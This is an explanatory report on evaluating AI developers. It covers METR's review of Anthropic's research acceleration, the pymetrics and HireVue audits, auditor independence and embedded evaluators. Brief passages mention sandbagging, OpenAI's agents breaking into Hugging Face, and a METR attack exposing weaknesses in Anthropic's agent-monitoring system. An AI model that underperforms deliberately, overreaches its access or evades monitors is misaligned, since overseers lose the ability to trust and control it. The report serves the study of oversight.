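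This is a serious reason, because if the danger is that AI development will speed up too much, a published guide to speeding it up would add to the danger. But the reason also suits a company that wants to keep its methods from competitors, and outsiders cannot judge whether each redaction was necessary without seeing what Anthropic removed.

Readers can still compare the August statement with the definition of the threshold and see how much METR's benchmark estimate changes with its assumptions. That published evidence points to faster progress but does not establish a doubling, because analyses that fit about equally well give figures as low as 1.1. To accept "about twice as fast", readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen. METR thought the public had to do this "much more than would be ideal."

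Mowshowitz infers that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. He may be right, since METR found the redacted evidence more informative. But METR also cautioned that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. The full text might therefore convince some readers and not others.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold

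Cotra concludes from METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company has already crossed the threshold. She reads the threshold as requiring that capabilities improve twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and that AI is plausibly the cause. METR's central estimates seem to satisfy both conditions. Her conclusion is about the autumn, so it does not contradict the researchers who thought Anthropic had probably not crossed the threshold by July.

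Her conclusion depends partly on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been an unusually slow period for Anthropic. If the company had once sustained a faster pace without AI, the speed-up relative to that pace would be less than 2. Zinner says the policy also compares progress with the pace Anthropic would expect today without significant help from AI. On METR's central figures, that speed-up is 1.7, as calculated above. If AI's share is 80 per cent, progress would have to reach about 2.7 times its old rate before AI had doubled it by this measure. METR would not have been surprised by a figure that high, but did not think it the most likely.

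Anthropic reached the same conclusion as Cotra within days, but on different grounds. At the beginning of November, while preparing to sell shares to the public, it warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it told them it had determined that the threshold was met. The policy allows Anthropic to count an expected doubling as well as an observed one, and the company based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. On 9 November, it had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain."

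There is a good argument for acting on forecasts. Test scores show that research has accelerated only after the research has produced a better model, and Anthropic admitted in its 2 November filing that it had previously failed to notice such an acceleration in time. But a decision based on forecasts is harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models during its eleven weeks at the company, but Anthropic redacted them, along with other evidence.

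## Narrow and comprehensive scope

The scope of an evaluation is what it covers, including which properties, which version and which uses. METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic addressed only how fast the company was improving its models. It did not show whether those models give sound medical advice or treat job applicants fairly. A wider scope leaves fewer gaps, but it costs more and usually gives the evaluator less time for each part.

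### From one property to every risk

The narrowest evaluations NTIA describes check one property, such as a system's accuracy or whether its results are unlawfully discriminatory. A broader evaluation examines the system's design and how the company governs it, but only for a few objectives. For example, an evaluator concerned with intellectual property might look at where the training data came from and how the company decides which data it may use. A comprehensive evaluation covers governance, design and uses for every identified risk, from bias and privacy to whether the system works at all. Such an evaluation, which NTIA considers possible "in theory", would still miss any risk that nobody had identified.

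Scope also depends on whether the evaluator examines a model, a product or an organisation. All three kinds of evaluator could study fairness between men and women in the imaginary hiring tool. An evaluator of the model would compare the scores it gives to a fixed set of applications. An evaluator of the product would also consider the score an employer requires for an interview, because a small difference in scores can lead to a large difference in interview rates. An evaluator of the organisation would ask whether the company tests every version it sells and what it does about bad results.

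### Mistaking a part for the whole

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion that someone reaches by treating a finding about a part as if it settled the question about the whole. The original finding may be perfectly correct. They describe four ways this can happen at a company that develops advanced AI:

- The auditor examines the best-known product, but the company also runs research models, customised versions and internal tools with fewer restrictions.
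- The company changes something around the model after the audit, such as a filter or the tools the model can use. The model is the same but the product behaves differently.
- Parts that are safe separately become unsafe together. A model that refuses a harmful request in one conversation may still contribute to the same harm when software links many of its actions. The reverse also happens, when good controls make a worrying model fairly safe.
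- The company protects its public service well but its internal computers badly. A thief who copies the model can then run it without any of the safeguards the auditor tested.

Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should, above all, examine the company as a whole. They want a lead auditor to combine evidence about the company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance. Hardware matters partly because a company that cannot account for its computing power may be training or using a model the auditor doesn't know about.

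This argument is strong for dangers such as theft, where one weak point can defeat every other protection. It is weaker for a hospital choosing a sepsis model, because the hospital mainly needs to know how one product performs on its own patients. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, so they have an interest in larger audits. But two audits of hiring software show that a correct narrow finding can easily mislead.

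### Five questions about pymetrics

The company pymetrics sells a screening tool for employers. Applicants play twelve short games, and a model compares their play with that of the employer's best staff in the same job, typically 50 to 100 people. pymetrics promised to release a model only if it met the four-fifths guideline for sex and for race and ethnicity. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team from Northeastern University checked that promise in the summer of 2020.

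The team asked whether the software calculated the ratios correctly, whether the models used race or sex as an input, and whether a client could get a biased model past the check by supplying bad data. It also asked whether pymetrics guarded against mistakes by its own staff, and whether the way pymetrics prepared data distorted the check. The team read the source code, had the full data from one completed project, and did not tell pymetrics in advance which tests it would run. When given manipulated data, the software either produced a model that met the guideline or flagged the problem.

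The researchers found that nothing in pymetrics' software stopped an employee from releasing a model without checking it. The company relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the researchers considered reasonable protection.

The pymetrics auditors left out more than they examined. They had agreed beforehand not to question the four-fifths guideline and not to test combinations of groups, such as Asian women. They did not investigate whether the games measure anything that matters in a job, which they said was beyond their expertise as computer scientists. They also did not examine models customised for particular clients or the yearly checks that pymetrics runs on models already in use.

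pymetrics paid the university $104,465 as a research grant, and the researchers received all of it before they delivered their findings. They published the contract and budget on their page *Algorithm Audits*. They also wrote the final report without the company. In that report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues stated that pymetrics "passed this audit", subject to the limits they had listed. Four of the eight authors of the better-known conference paper worked for pymetrics, though according to the paper they did not alter the audit's methods or results.

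In 2026, researchers from Stanford, Chapman and Northeastern universities published a study of what happened when employers used the tool. They analysed more than 4 million applications to 156 employers, according to Fortune (2026). More than a quarter of the applications from Black job seekers were for positions where the gap in outcomes was large enough to attract federal scrutiny. One of the researchers told Marketplace that the company makes a real effort to remove bias but that its algorithm is still racially biased.

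The 2020 audit and the 2026 study can both be right. Before releasing a model, pymetrics tested it on a reference group, typically more than 10,000 people who had played the games before. Suppose 50 per cent of the white players in that group pass and 45 per cent of the Black players do, a ratio of 0.90. The people who apply to a particular bank differ from the reference group, and the same model might pass 56 per cent of white applicants and 42 per cent of Black ones, a ratio of 0.75. The Northeastern team confirmed that pymetrics ran its check before release as promised. It expressly excluded the company's checks on real applicants, and its findings covered only the software as it stood in 2020.

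### HireVue's "representative" case

HireVue, which sells video interviews and other assessments to employers, hired the consultancy O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA) in 2020. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use of HireVue's software, ready-made assessments for students and others starting their careers. Applicants answered questions on camera and played games, and the software scored them on eight qualities, such as adaptability. The highest-ranked applicants got an interview, the lowest were rejected, and a person reviewed the rest.

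ORCAA worked mainly by talking to people. It asked HireVue's staff, a client, an academic and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates how the assessments could fail, and agreed a list of remedies with HireVue. It did not examine the code or training data, according to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), although HireVue said it had not restricted the auditors' access.

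These conversations led to at least one discovery, which concerned the 5 per cent or so of videos that HireVue's software set aside for a person to score because they contained too little speech. Analysis prompted by the audit showed that the rate differed between ethnic groups, mainly because minority candidates more often gave very short answers. HireVue checked that its training data included enough such answers and began scoring them automatically. This closed the gap in human review rates, but it does not show that the software scores short answers fairly.

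ORCAA acknowledged that its work was "not a comprehensive audit", that it had not covered assessments designed for particular clients, and that the case was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall". It also relied on HireVue's account of which remedies were complete.

In its announcement, HireVue (2021) called the case "representative". It also changed a quotation from ORCAA, which had written that "the assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", meaning the ready-made assessments it had examined. HireVue replaced "the" with its own name in square brackets, so the sentence seemed to cover everything it sold. A blog post, *Industry leadership*, included the company's name in the quotation without brackets.

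HireVue replied to critics that it had released the report and specified which use the audit covered. The next sentence of the announcement does specify it. HireVue also told The Markup that the case overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates take. That may be true, but HireVue called the case representative even though ORCAA had declined to. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* calls the announcement a misrepresentation.

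| | pymetrics | HireVue |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator** | Northeastern University | ORCAA |
| **What it examined** | Code, documents and data behind a fairness check | Documents and the concerns of people involved, for one use |
| **Some of what it left out** | Real applicants, customised models, job performance | Code, training data, custom assessments, job performance |
| **Who paid** | pymetrics, through a research grant | HireVue |
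| **How the public heard** | The researchers' own report and a joint paper | ORCAA's report and HireVue's announcement |

Brookings judged the pymetrics audit to be much more thorough, which is fair, but it was not broader in every way. The Northeastern team did not ask applicants' representatives what worried them. Neither audit showed that the software picks good employees. ORCAA confirmed that HireVue's models could predict the scores that trained reviewers or psychometric tests would give, but it did not check whether people with high scores go on to do the job well.

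### Certifying how a company is run

An evaluator can also examine an organisation rather than its products. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, which consists of the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews it uses to manage its work with AI. An outside body can certify that an organisation meets these requirements.

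The certifier attests to the management system, not to how well a product performs. The standard sets no minimum accuracy and has no equivalent of the 80 per cent rule. The maker of the imaginary hiring tool passed its own fairness test only because it used an unusual group of applicants. A certified company could make the same mistake even if it assigned the test to a named employee, ran it on schedule, recorded the result and discussed it at a management meeting. A careful certifier might notice the poor sample, but would not normally rerun the test with a better one.

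A customer who takes the certificate as evidence that the tool is fair makes the abstraction error in reverse, by applying a finding about the whole company to one of its parts. But the certificate, as evidence of a sound management system, gives some reason to expect that the company will test new versions of the tool. A product test cannot provide this, and the ratio it measures may be out of date as soon as the company releases a new version.

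Auditors sometimes rely on such evidence for subjects outside the scope of their audits. Neither the Northeastern team nor ORCAA tested how well the hiring companies protected applicants' data. Both cited the companies' work under ISO/IEC 27001, a management standard for information security. ORCAA explained that it was not an expert in cybersecurity.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, a paper from Carnegie Mellon University, groups ISO/IEC 42001 with guidance that organisations mainly use internally. It aims to let outsiders judge both the development process and the resulting system.

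### From interviews to a single grade

The method is still a prototype. The evaluator first interviews the system's leaders, designers, developers, deployers and users, as well as the people it affects. The questions range from why the organisation wanted the system to how the organisation monitors it. The evaluator also collects data, code, models and documents.

The evaluator then fills in a "maturity matrix", a table of good practices that describes what each level looks like. The report template lists 41 subjects across five stages of a system's life. Each subject gets one grade for process and another for outcomes, on a scale of Lagging, Basic, Intermediate and Industry-Leading. For example, a team that has not thought about how to monitor its system is Lagging in process. A team that has planned its monitoring well but built nothing gets a good grade for process and a bad one for outcomes.

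Finally, the evaluator combines these 82 grades into one of four overall ratings:

1. The evaluator did not have enough access.
2. The system falls short of basic expectations.
3. It meets basic expectations but not best practice.
4. It meets best practice.

The weakest result decides the overall rating. A single Lagging grade limits the whole system to a 2, however good the other 81 are. If lack of access leaves even one subject ungraded, the system gets a 1. This rule discourages secrecy, but it can also obscure a failure. If a system has a known failure, the company could withhold one unrelated file, and the overall rating would be "inadequate access" instead of a finding that the system falls short. Readers would have to look at the detailed grades to find the failure.

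The researchers tried the method on two systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private company, where they interviewed four people. The company had started the project with little evidence that it was feasible, largely because its leaders wanted to be seen doing something with AI. It had not properly consulted the intended users, and one designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". The other was a system for allocating housing assistance at a public agency, where they interviewed seven people. One user wanted to know how the model affected people who needed housing, but had no way to find out.

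An accuracy test would probably have missed both problems. The document tool might have tagged every page correctly and still wasted money. The early results support the idea that a broad evaluation can find failures that no narrow one was designed to detect.

They are much weaker evidence that the grades are right. The researchers collected no data on the outcomes of either system, so they did not really test half of the matrix. They had drafted the matrix partly from the first set of interviews. The document tool was already out of use when they studied it, and they spoke to nobody from the communities the housing system affects. They did not report whether two evaluators working separately would give the same grades. Some of the funding came from a university centre sponsored by PwC, which has proposed outside assurance for AI.

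The researchers also interviewed six specialists, who mostly thought the method was complete and easy to learn. But one found it too general, and another thought it was less suitable for general-purpose AI. A third could not "fathom any organization that I worked with" agreeing to this kind of outside evaluation.

### Ten findings and one verdict

Combining many findings also creates a statistical problem. Suppose an evaluator reaches ten findings about a system, each with a 95 per cent chance of being right, and a mistake in one has no bearing on the others. The chance that all ten are right is

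0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

An evaluator who reports that the system passes on all ten counts therefore has about a 40 per cent chance of being wrong about at least one. To be 95 per cent sure of the whole list, the evaluator would need each finding to be about 99.5 per cent reliable.

Mistakes in an evaluation are often connected. If ten findings all depend on one set of test data and the data are bad, many of them may be wrong together. If each finding has a 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right could be anywhere from 50 to 95 per cent, depending on how far the mistakes overlap. The reader cannot work out the figure without knowing which findings share evidence.

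Hiring ten separate evaluators would not improve these odds. The odds are a reason to distrust the combined verdict, but each finding in a broad evaluation is still 95 per cent reliable, the same as in a narrow one. An evaluator who examines only one property provides no information about the other nine.

Dividing a limited budget among many properties also makes each finding less reliable. Suppose an evaluator can afford 1,000 test cases, and the system has a dangerous fault that appears in 1 per cent of cases of one kind. If the evaluator spends the whole budget on that kind, the fault is almost certain to appear. If the evaluator divides the budget equally among ten kinds, this one gets only 100 cases, and there is a 37 per cent chance of seeing no failure (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). But an evaluator who used all 1,000 cases on one of the other nine kinds would have no chance of finding the fault.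 Concentrating on one property makes sense only if the evaluator has good reason to think that property matters most.

A single overall grade can hide what the evaluator found. If a system scores 95 out of 100 on nine properties and 20 on the security of applicants' data, its average is 87.5, which sounds respectable. The weakest-result rule used at Carnegie Mellon avoids this, but it gives the same rating to a system with one serious fault and a system with thirty. The rule is also very sensitive to evaluators' mistakes. If an evaluator had a 2 per cent chance of wrongly marking each of the 82 items as Lagging, a good system would have about an 81 per cent chance of getting at least one such mark and being limited to a rating of 2.

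A buyer comparing twenty products may still want one grade to narrow the choice. The evaluator can provide one if the separate results appear beside it. The Carnegie Mellon template does this with a rating for each stage and a colour-coded table of every subject.

### Writing down the scope

The same template opens with a scope statement that names the system, the organisation, the date, the people interviewed and the material reviewed. Brundage and colleagues would add the audit's AI Assurance Level and the assumptions its conclusions depend on. A conclusion should lapse if the company later changes something the auditor assumed would stay the same.

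Evaluators should also list what they left out, and why, as Wilson and colleagues did. Their list lets a reader distinguish things that pymetrics had asked them to accept, such as the four-fifths guideline, from things they lacked the skill to judge. The imaginary hiring company's evaluator might write:

> In March we tested version 4.2 of the standard tool on 1,000 applications for office jobs in New York. We compared the rates at which it recommended men and women. We did not test race, age or disability, whether the people it recommends do well in the job, or versions adapted for particular clients. The company asked us to leave out the adapted versions.

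The most important limits on a finding belong in the same sentence as the finding. ORCAA explained its scope clearly on the first page of its report, but its main finding began with "the assessments", so HireVue could quote it without the explanation. If ORCAA had written "the ready-made assessments for early-career candidates", HireVue would have had to delete words to make the claim sound broader.

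### Dividing the work

Several narrow evaluations are often better than one broad one when the subjects need different skills. The Northeastern team could read source code but could not judge the psychology behind the games, which an occupational psychologist could have assessed in a separate study. Narrow evaluations also suit systems whose parts change at different speeds, because a company that had to repeat a comprehensive evaluation after every update would probably never finish one. Brundage and colleagues suggest periodic reviews for slow-moving matters such as governance, and automated monitoring for settings that may change from week to week.

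Readers may also need different kinds of evaluation. A regulator enforcing a discrimination law wants a precise ratio, and a judgement on the company's culture would be little use in court. Cost also limits scope. pymetrics paid more than $100,000 to have one promise about one product checked, and few small companies could afford the same depth on every subject.

A broad evaluation is better when the danger comes from how the parts interact, or when nobody yet knows where to look for it. Ten specialists could each approve one part of a system without anyone considering how the parts work together. The document-tagging project failed for a reason that no specialist would have listed.

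NTIA suggests, as a compromise, that evaluators use a common core standard and add modules for a particular industry or type of model. All hiring tools might get the same basic checks on security and record-keeping, with extra modules for those that analyse video. Customers could then compare products on the core and pay for deeper evaluation only where they need it. However, a company that chooses its own modules can leave out the one it expects to fail. Brundage and colleagues propose that specialists do the separate parts under a lead auditor, who would be responsible for the interactions between the parts and for anything no specialist had covered.

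## Outside evaluators: payment, access and the right to publish

An auditor who covers every part of a company can still produce an unreliable report if the company can withhold records, delete the worst findings or hire somebody more lenient next year. Evaluators' independence depends on who selects them, who pays them, what they may see, who can stop or edit their report, and whether anyone checks their work. An evaluator can be independent in some of these respects but not others. The Northeastern team that examined pymetrics took the company's money but wrote its own report. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory that tests AI models, is taking no money from OpenAI for its work there, but OpenAI decides what Transluce's staff may see.

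### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on selection and payment comes from factories. In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, many polluting plants had to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose its own auditor and paid the fee. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try a different system. They took 473 plants, left about half of them under the old rules, and moved the other half, chosen at random, to new ones for two years:

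- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The researchers also arranged their own measurements at plants in both groups. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the true share was 59 per cent. Auditors had put many of the false readings just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once and were more truthful under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest people with honest ones.

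The plants' emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, mainly because the worst polluters cut back. These plants had the most to lose from an honest report, because the regulator could penalise them heavily.

### How far the result carries over to AI

The experiment is strong evidence that outside auditors can produce nearly worthless reports when their clients choose and pay them. Because the plants got all the changes together, it does not show which mattered most, and an AI industry that copied only the central fund might gain much less.

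Random re-checks should work well for some AI evaluations. If a company keeps a copy of the model that an evaluator tested, a second evaluator can repeat a sample of the tests and compare scores. But unlike a chimney's emission rate, which has a true value, METR's conclusion that a risk is "very low" rests on judgement, so a second evaluator's disagreement would not show that METR had made an error.

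Random assignment is harder because it requires several auditors who can all do the job, and few organisations can judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. The company would also have to accept the auditor it was assigned. The law required this of Gujarat's plants, but an AI developer that has volunteered for an evaluation can usually withdraw.

Payment is already less of a problem in AI than it was in Gujarat, at least in stated policy. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers payment to all its outside assessors, that some decline it, and that payment never depends on the results. Brundage and colleagues consider the last rule necessary but too weak, since an evaluator may still believe that a harsh report will lose it the next contract. Rules for financial auditors often treat a client as a threat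 to independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. There are so few leading AI developers that a specialist evaluator could hardly stay below that limit. With six clients paying equal fees, each would provide about 17 per cent.

An evaluator that refuses payment avoids this difficulty but still needs the company's permission to return, as would one paid centrally. The Gujarat result therefore supports changing how AI evaluators are paid, but it also suggests that more is needed, especially where companies grant access voluntarily.

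### What different kinds of access can rule out

An evaluator with query access sends a system questions or tasks and studies the responses. One dangerous answer is enough to prove that a fault exists, but safe answers are weaker evidence that there is none. Suppose a system handles 1,000 test requests safely. If it failed on 0.3 per cent of such requests, the evaluator would have only a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the true rate is probably lower. But if the system receives ten million similar requests a day, the result is still consistent with nearly 30,000 failures a day. The test also provides no evidence about kinds of request that the evaluator never tried.

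Query access can go well beyond what an ordinary customer gets. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to test several versions of a model, read the reasoning it writes before it answers, and switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, because those filters can make a model look less capable than it is.

An evaluator with access to a model's internals can examine its weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and the calculations it performs while answering. The evaluator can also train the model a little further to see whether an ability appears that questions alone did not bring out. This helps to rule out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, but not completely, because researchers still understand only part of what happens inside a model.

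Neither kind of access shows how the company behaves. The maker of the imaginary hiring tool could have tested it five times and published the best result, and an outsider could query the tool for a year without finding out. Test logs would show the other four attempts. An evaluator with internal documents can rule out, at least for the records examined, that the company picked its evidence selectively or skipped a required check. For its May 2026 examination of Anthropic's claims about automated research, METR saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages missing from the public risk report, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions.

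Documents record what staff were supposed to do, or what they chose to write down. An evaluator who interviews staff can find out whether they follow the procedures and hear about problems that no document mentions. "They tell you what you're missing," says Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Interviews are weaker evidence if the company chooses who is interviewed or listens in.

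An evaluator may need several kinds of access to answer one question. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes an investigation at OpenAI in July and August 2026, after the company's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research spent six days in OpenAI's offices. They could study what OpenAI's agents had done, but they could not directly access data from the relevant infrastructure. They also could not query the model involved to see whether it would do the same in slightly different circumstances. They had so much material that they left substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

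A pilot at Anthropic in March had a narrower aim and went better. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. Querying the finished model would not have revealed them, because they were in the monitoring system. Charnock and colleagues call this kind of work an embedded assessment, in which outsiders, usually working in a company's offices, get access to its systems, staff and documents similar to what employees have.

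### What each assurance level takes on trust

Evaluators take some things on trust, however much access they have. Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels grade audits largely by how much the auditors take on trust.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor still takes on trust | Rough cost | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1** (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Most of what the company states about itself | $300,000–$600,000 | Already possible |
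| **AAL-2** (moderate) | Months | The records sampled are typical, and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| **AAL-3** (high) | Several years | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| **AAL-4** (very high) | Continuous | Nobody has found an entirely new way round the checks | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

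The researchers described the costs as very uncertain, and the two later dates depended on large investments beginning soon. At the time of writing, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

To see how the levels differ, suppose a company states that it has not trained any powerful models beyond those it has disclosed. At AAL-1, the auditor mostly accepts the company's signed statement. The auditor's own work is a few weeks of testing one system, which can reveal dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, or an obvious conflict between the company's policies and its documents.

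At AAL-2, the auditor also sees records of how the company has used its computing power, interviews staff in several departments, and repeats some of the company's tests. These checks would probably expose a model the company had forgotten to report, but would not expose one it had deliberately kept out of the records. The auditor also checks that the model under test is the one customers are using, for example by comparing statistical patterns in the two models' outputs.

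At AAL-3, the auditor can examine any part of the company and continuously monitors its computing power, so a large undisclosed project should leave some computing power unaccounted for. The company could still hide a project by tampering with the monitoring. AAL-4 is meant to detect such tampering. Several audit teams would work separately, inspect buildings at short notice, check hardware for tampering, and offer rewards to employees who reported hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this level of assurance to verify an agreement on AI between the United States and China.

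A buyer choosing a customer-service chatbot would waste money on an inspection rigorous enough to verify a treaty. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for the most capable AI systems and AAL-2 as the next goal for the field's leading companies. Those companies have the strongest reason to want the higher levels to stay unattainable, because an honest company gains little from an audit that could detect fraud unless its customers or regulators demand one.

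METR's November assessment of Anthropic had several features of AAL-2, including interviews and a broad range of internal data. But METR did not run the company's unreleased models, and because Anthropic could refuse individual requests, METR did not have the authority that AAL-3 calls for. The arrangements OpenAI announced in November do not give evaluators that authority either.

### Vetoes, redactions and silent exits

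Access does the public little good if the evaluator cannot report its findings. A company may have the right to veto a report, remove passages, delay publication, or withdraw from the evaluation before there is anything to publish.

In 2025, OpenAI's contracts with outsiders who tested its models before release let them publish research only if they first submitted it to the company and got written approval, according to excerpts that OpenAI published. OpenAI treated anything a tester discovered by using an unreleased model as confidential, and in one of the excerpts it also treated the terms of the agreement as confidential. If a tester found a danger in a model that OpenAI then kept for internal use, the tester could not publish the finding without permission. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy. METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular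 all published work after such a review, but readers could not tell what, if anything, OpenAI had rejected.

Published reports can still be accurate when companies have a veto, which mainly affects what readers can infer when there is no report. Suppose 300 companies each sell a hiring tool, and 30 per cent of the tools break the law. An evaluator accurately tests 100 typical ones, and the makers of the 30 that break the law veto publication. Every report that customers see is correct, but 230 tools have no report, and customers can't tell whether a maker suppressed a bad result or never commissioned a test. The chance that one of these tools breaks the law is 90 in 230, or 39 per cent, only a little above the 30 per cent average for all hiring tools. If the evaluator could publish a list of the tools it had tested, customers could identify the 30 to avoid as those on the list without a report.

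METR's agreements for its Frontier Risk Report did not let the four companies approve the public version. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, some of which had required it to submit reports for approval. But any company could leave silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its confidential information. Readers therefore cannot tell whether another company joined and then dropped out.

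The companies could also remove or anonymise confidential information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only where it thought it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that some interesting supporting details were removed without readers being told. A week before publication, METR sent the companies a draft for information rather than approval, and then made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

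METR also disclosed that its need for good relationships with AI companies had affected some of its decisions. It seldom objected to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. METR gave these omissions as an example of how its relationships had influenced its work, but they are not evidence that it hid a serious finding, since any careful evaluator would leave out a claim it could not defend. A contract that bans redactions would not prevent such omissions, because the evaluator makes them without the company asking.

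### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators access like that of employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work with this level of access. The team's six members use the company's equipment and offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their reports. However, the company can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

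OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors. All four arrangements are pilots, and they differ considerably.

| Evaluator and company | Work | Terms of publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Continuing risk assessments by a team of six | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months, a team of six; whether models try to undermine human control | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions; restrictions on using what employees say |
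| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one very large training run; a further test of monitoring is planned | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | OpenAI can request redactions; no results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internals during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

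Apollo Research specialises in detecting AI models that secretly work against their developers. It is under an unusual restriction on publishing what OpenAI employees say. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, which bar Apollo from publishing information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo would have to find the gap in the logs or get OpenAI to confirm the story before publishing it. This rule protects OpenAI against mistakes and gossip, but it also gives the company some control over evidence that may be embarrassing. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, which would let readers know that information is missing but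 not what it is.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits in public an essential part of the agreement. This is a sensible safeguard for a small group that cannot force a company to hand anything over. OpenAI also may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable, but it may remove confidential evidence behind a finding.

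Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may publish results only about released models, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. If the internal model turns out to be the most deceptive, the public will not learn that from Transluce. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete findings. OpenAI must approve the Transluce employees who take part, and it can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

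Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI is the furthest from an audit. The company studies what happens inside AI models, and OpenAI's researchers will be the main readers of its work. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but customers should not treat it as outside assurance.

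### Objections and the companies' reasons

Critics of OpenAI's programme mainly object that it does not provide the employee-like access that Sam Altman, the chief executive, promised in September. Von Arx told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, so an employee who wanted to raise a concern in confidence would have good reason not to approach them.

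OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Transluce agrees with the critics' main point, that its access is not comparable to an employee's, but by agreement with OpenAI it intends to do a more complete assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz seems right both to credit OpenAI for choosing capable evaluators when nobody had forced it to and to conclude that the programme falls short of the promise.

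SE Gyges makes a more basic objection to the arrangement at Anthropic in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), arguing that METR is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic could not take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would normally have to step aside.

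These ties are a reason to expect leniency, but they do not show that METR has been lenient. In November, METR published its finding that Anthropic's public statements understated how fast its research was accelerating, which an evaluator trying to please Anthropic would have had good reason to leave out. The point about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove those supervisors. Anthropic can end METR's access, and METR has to take that into account however honest its staff are.

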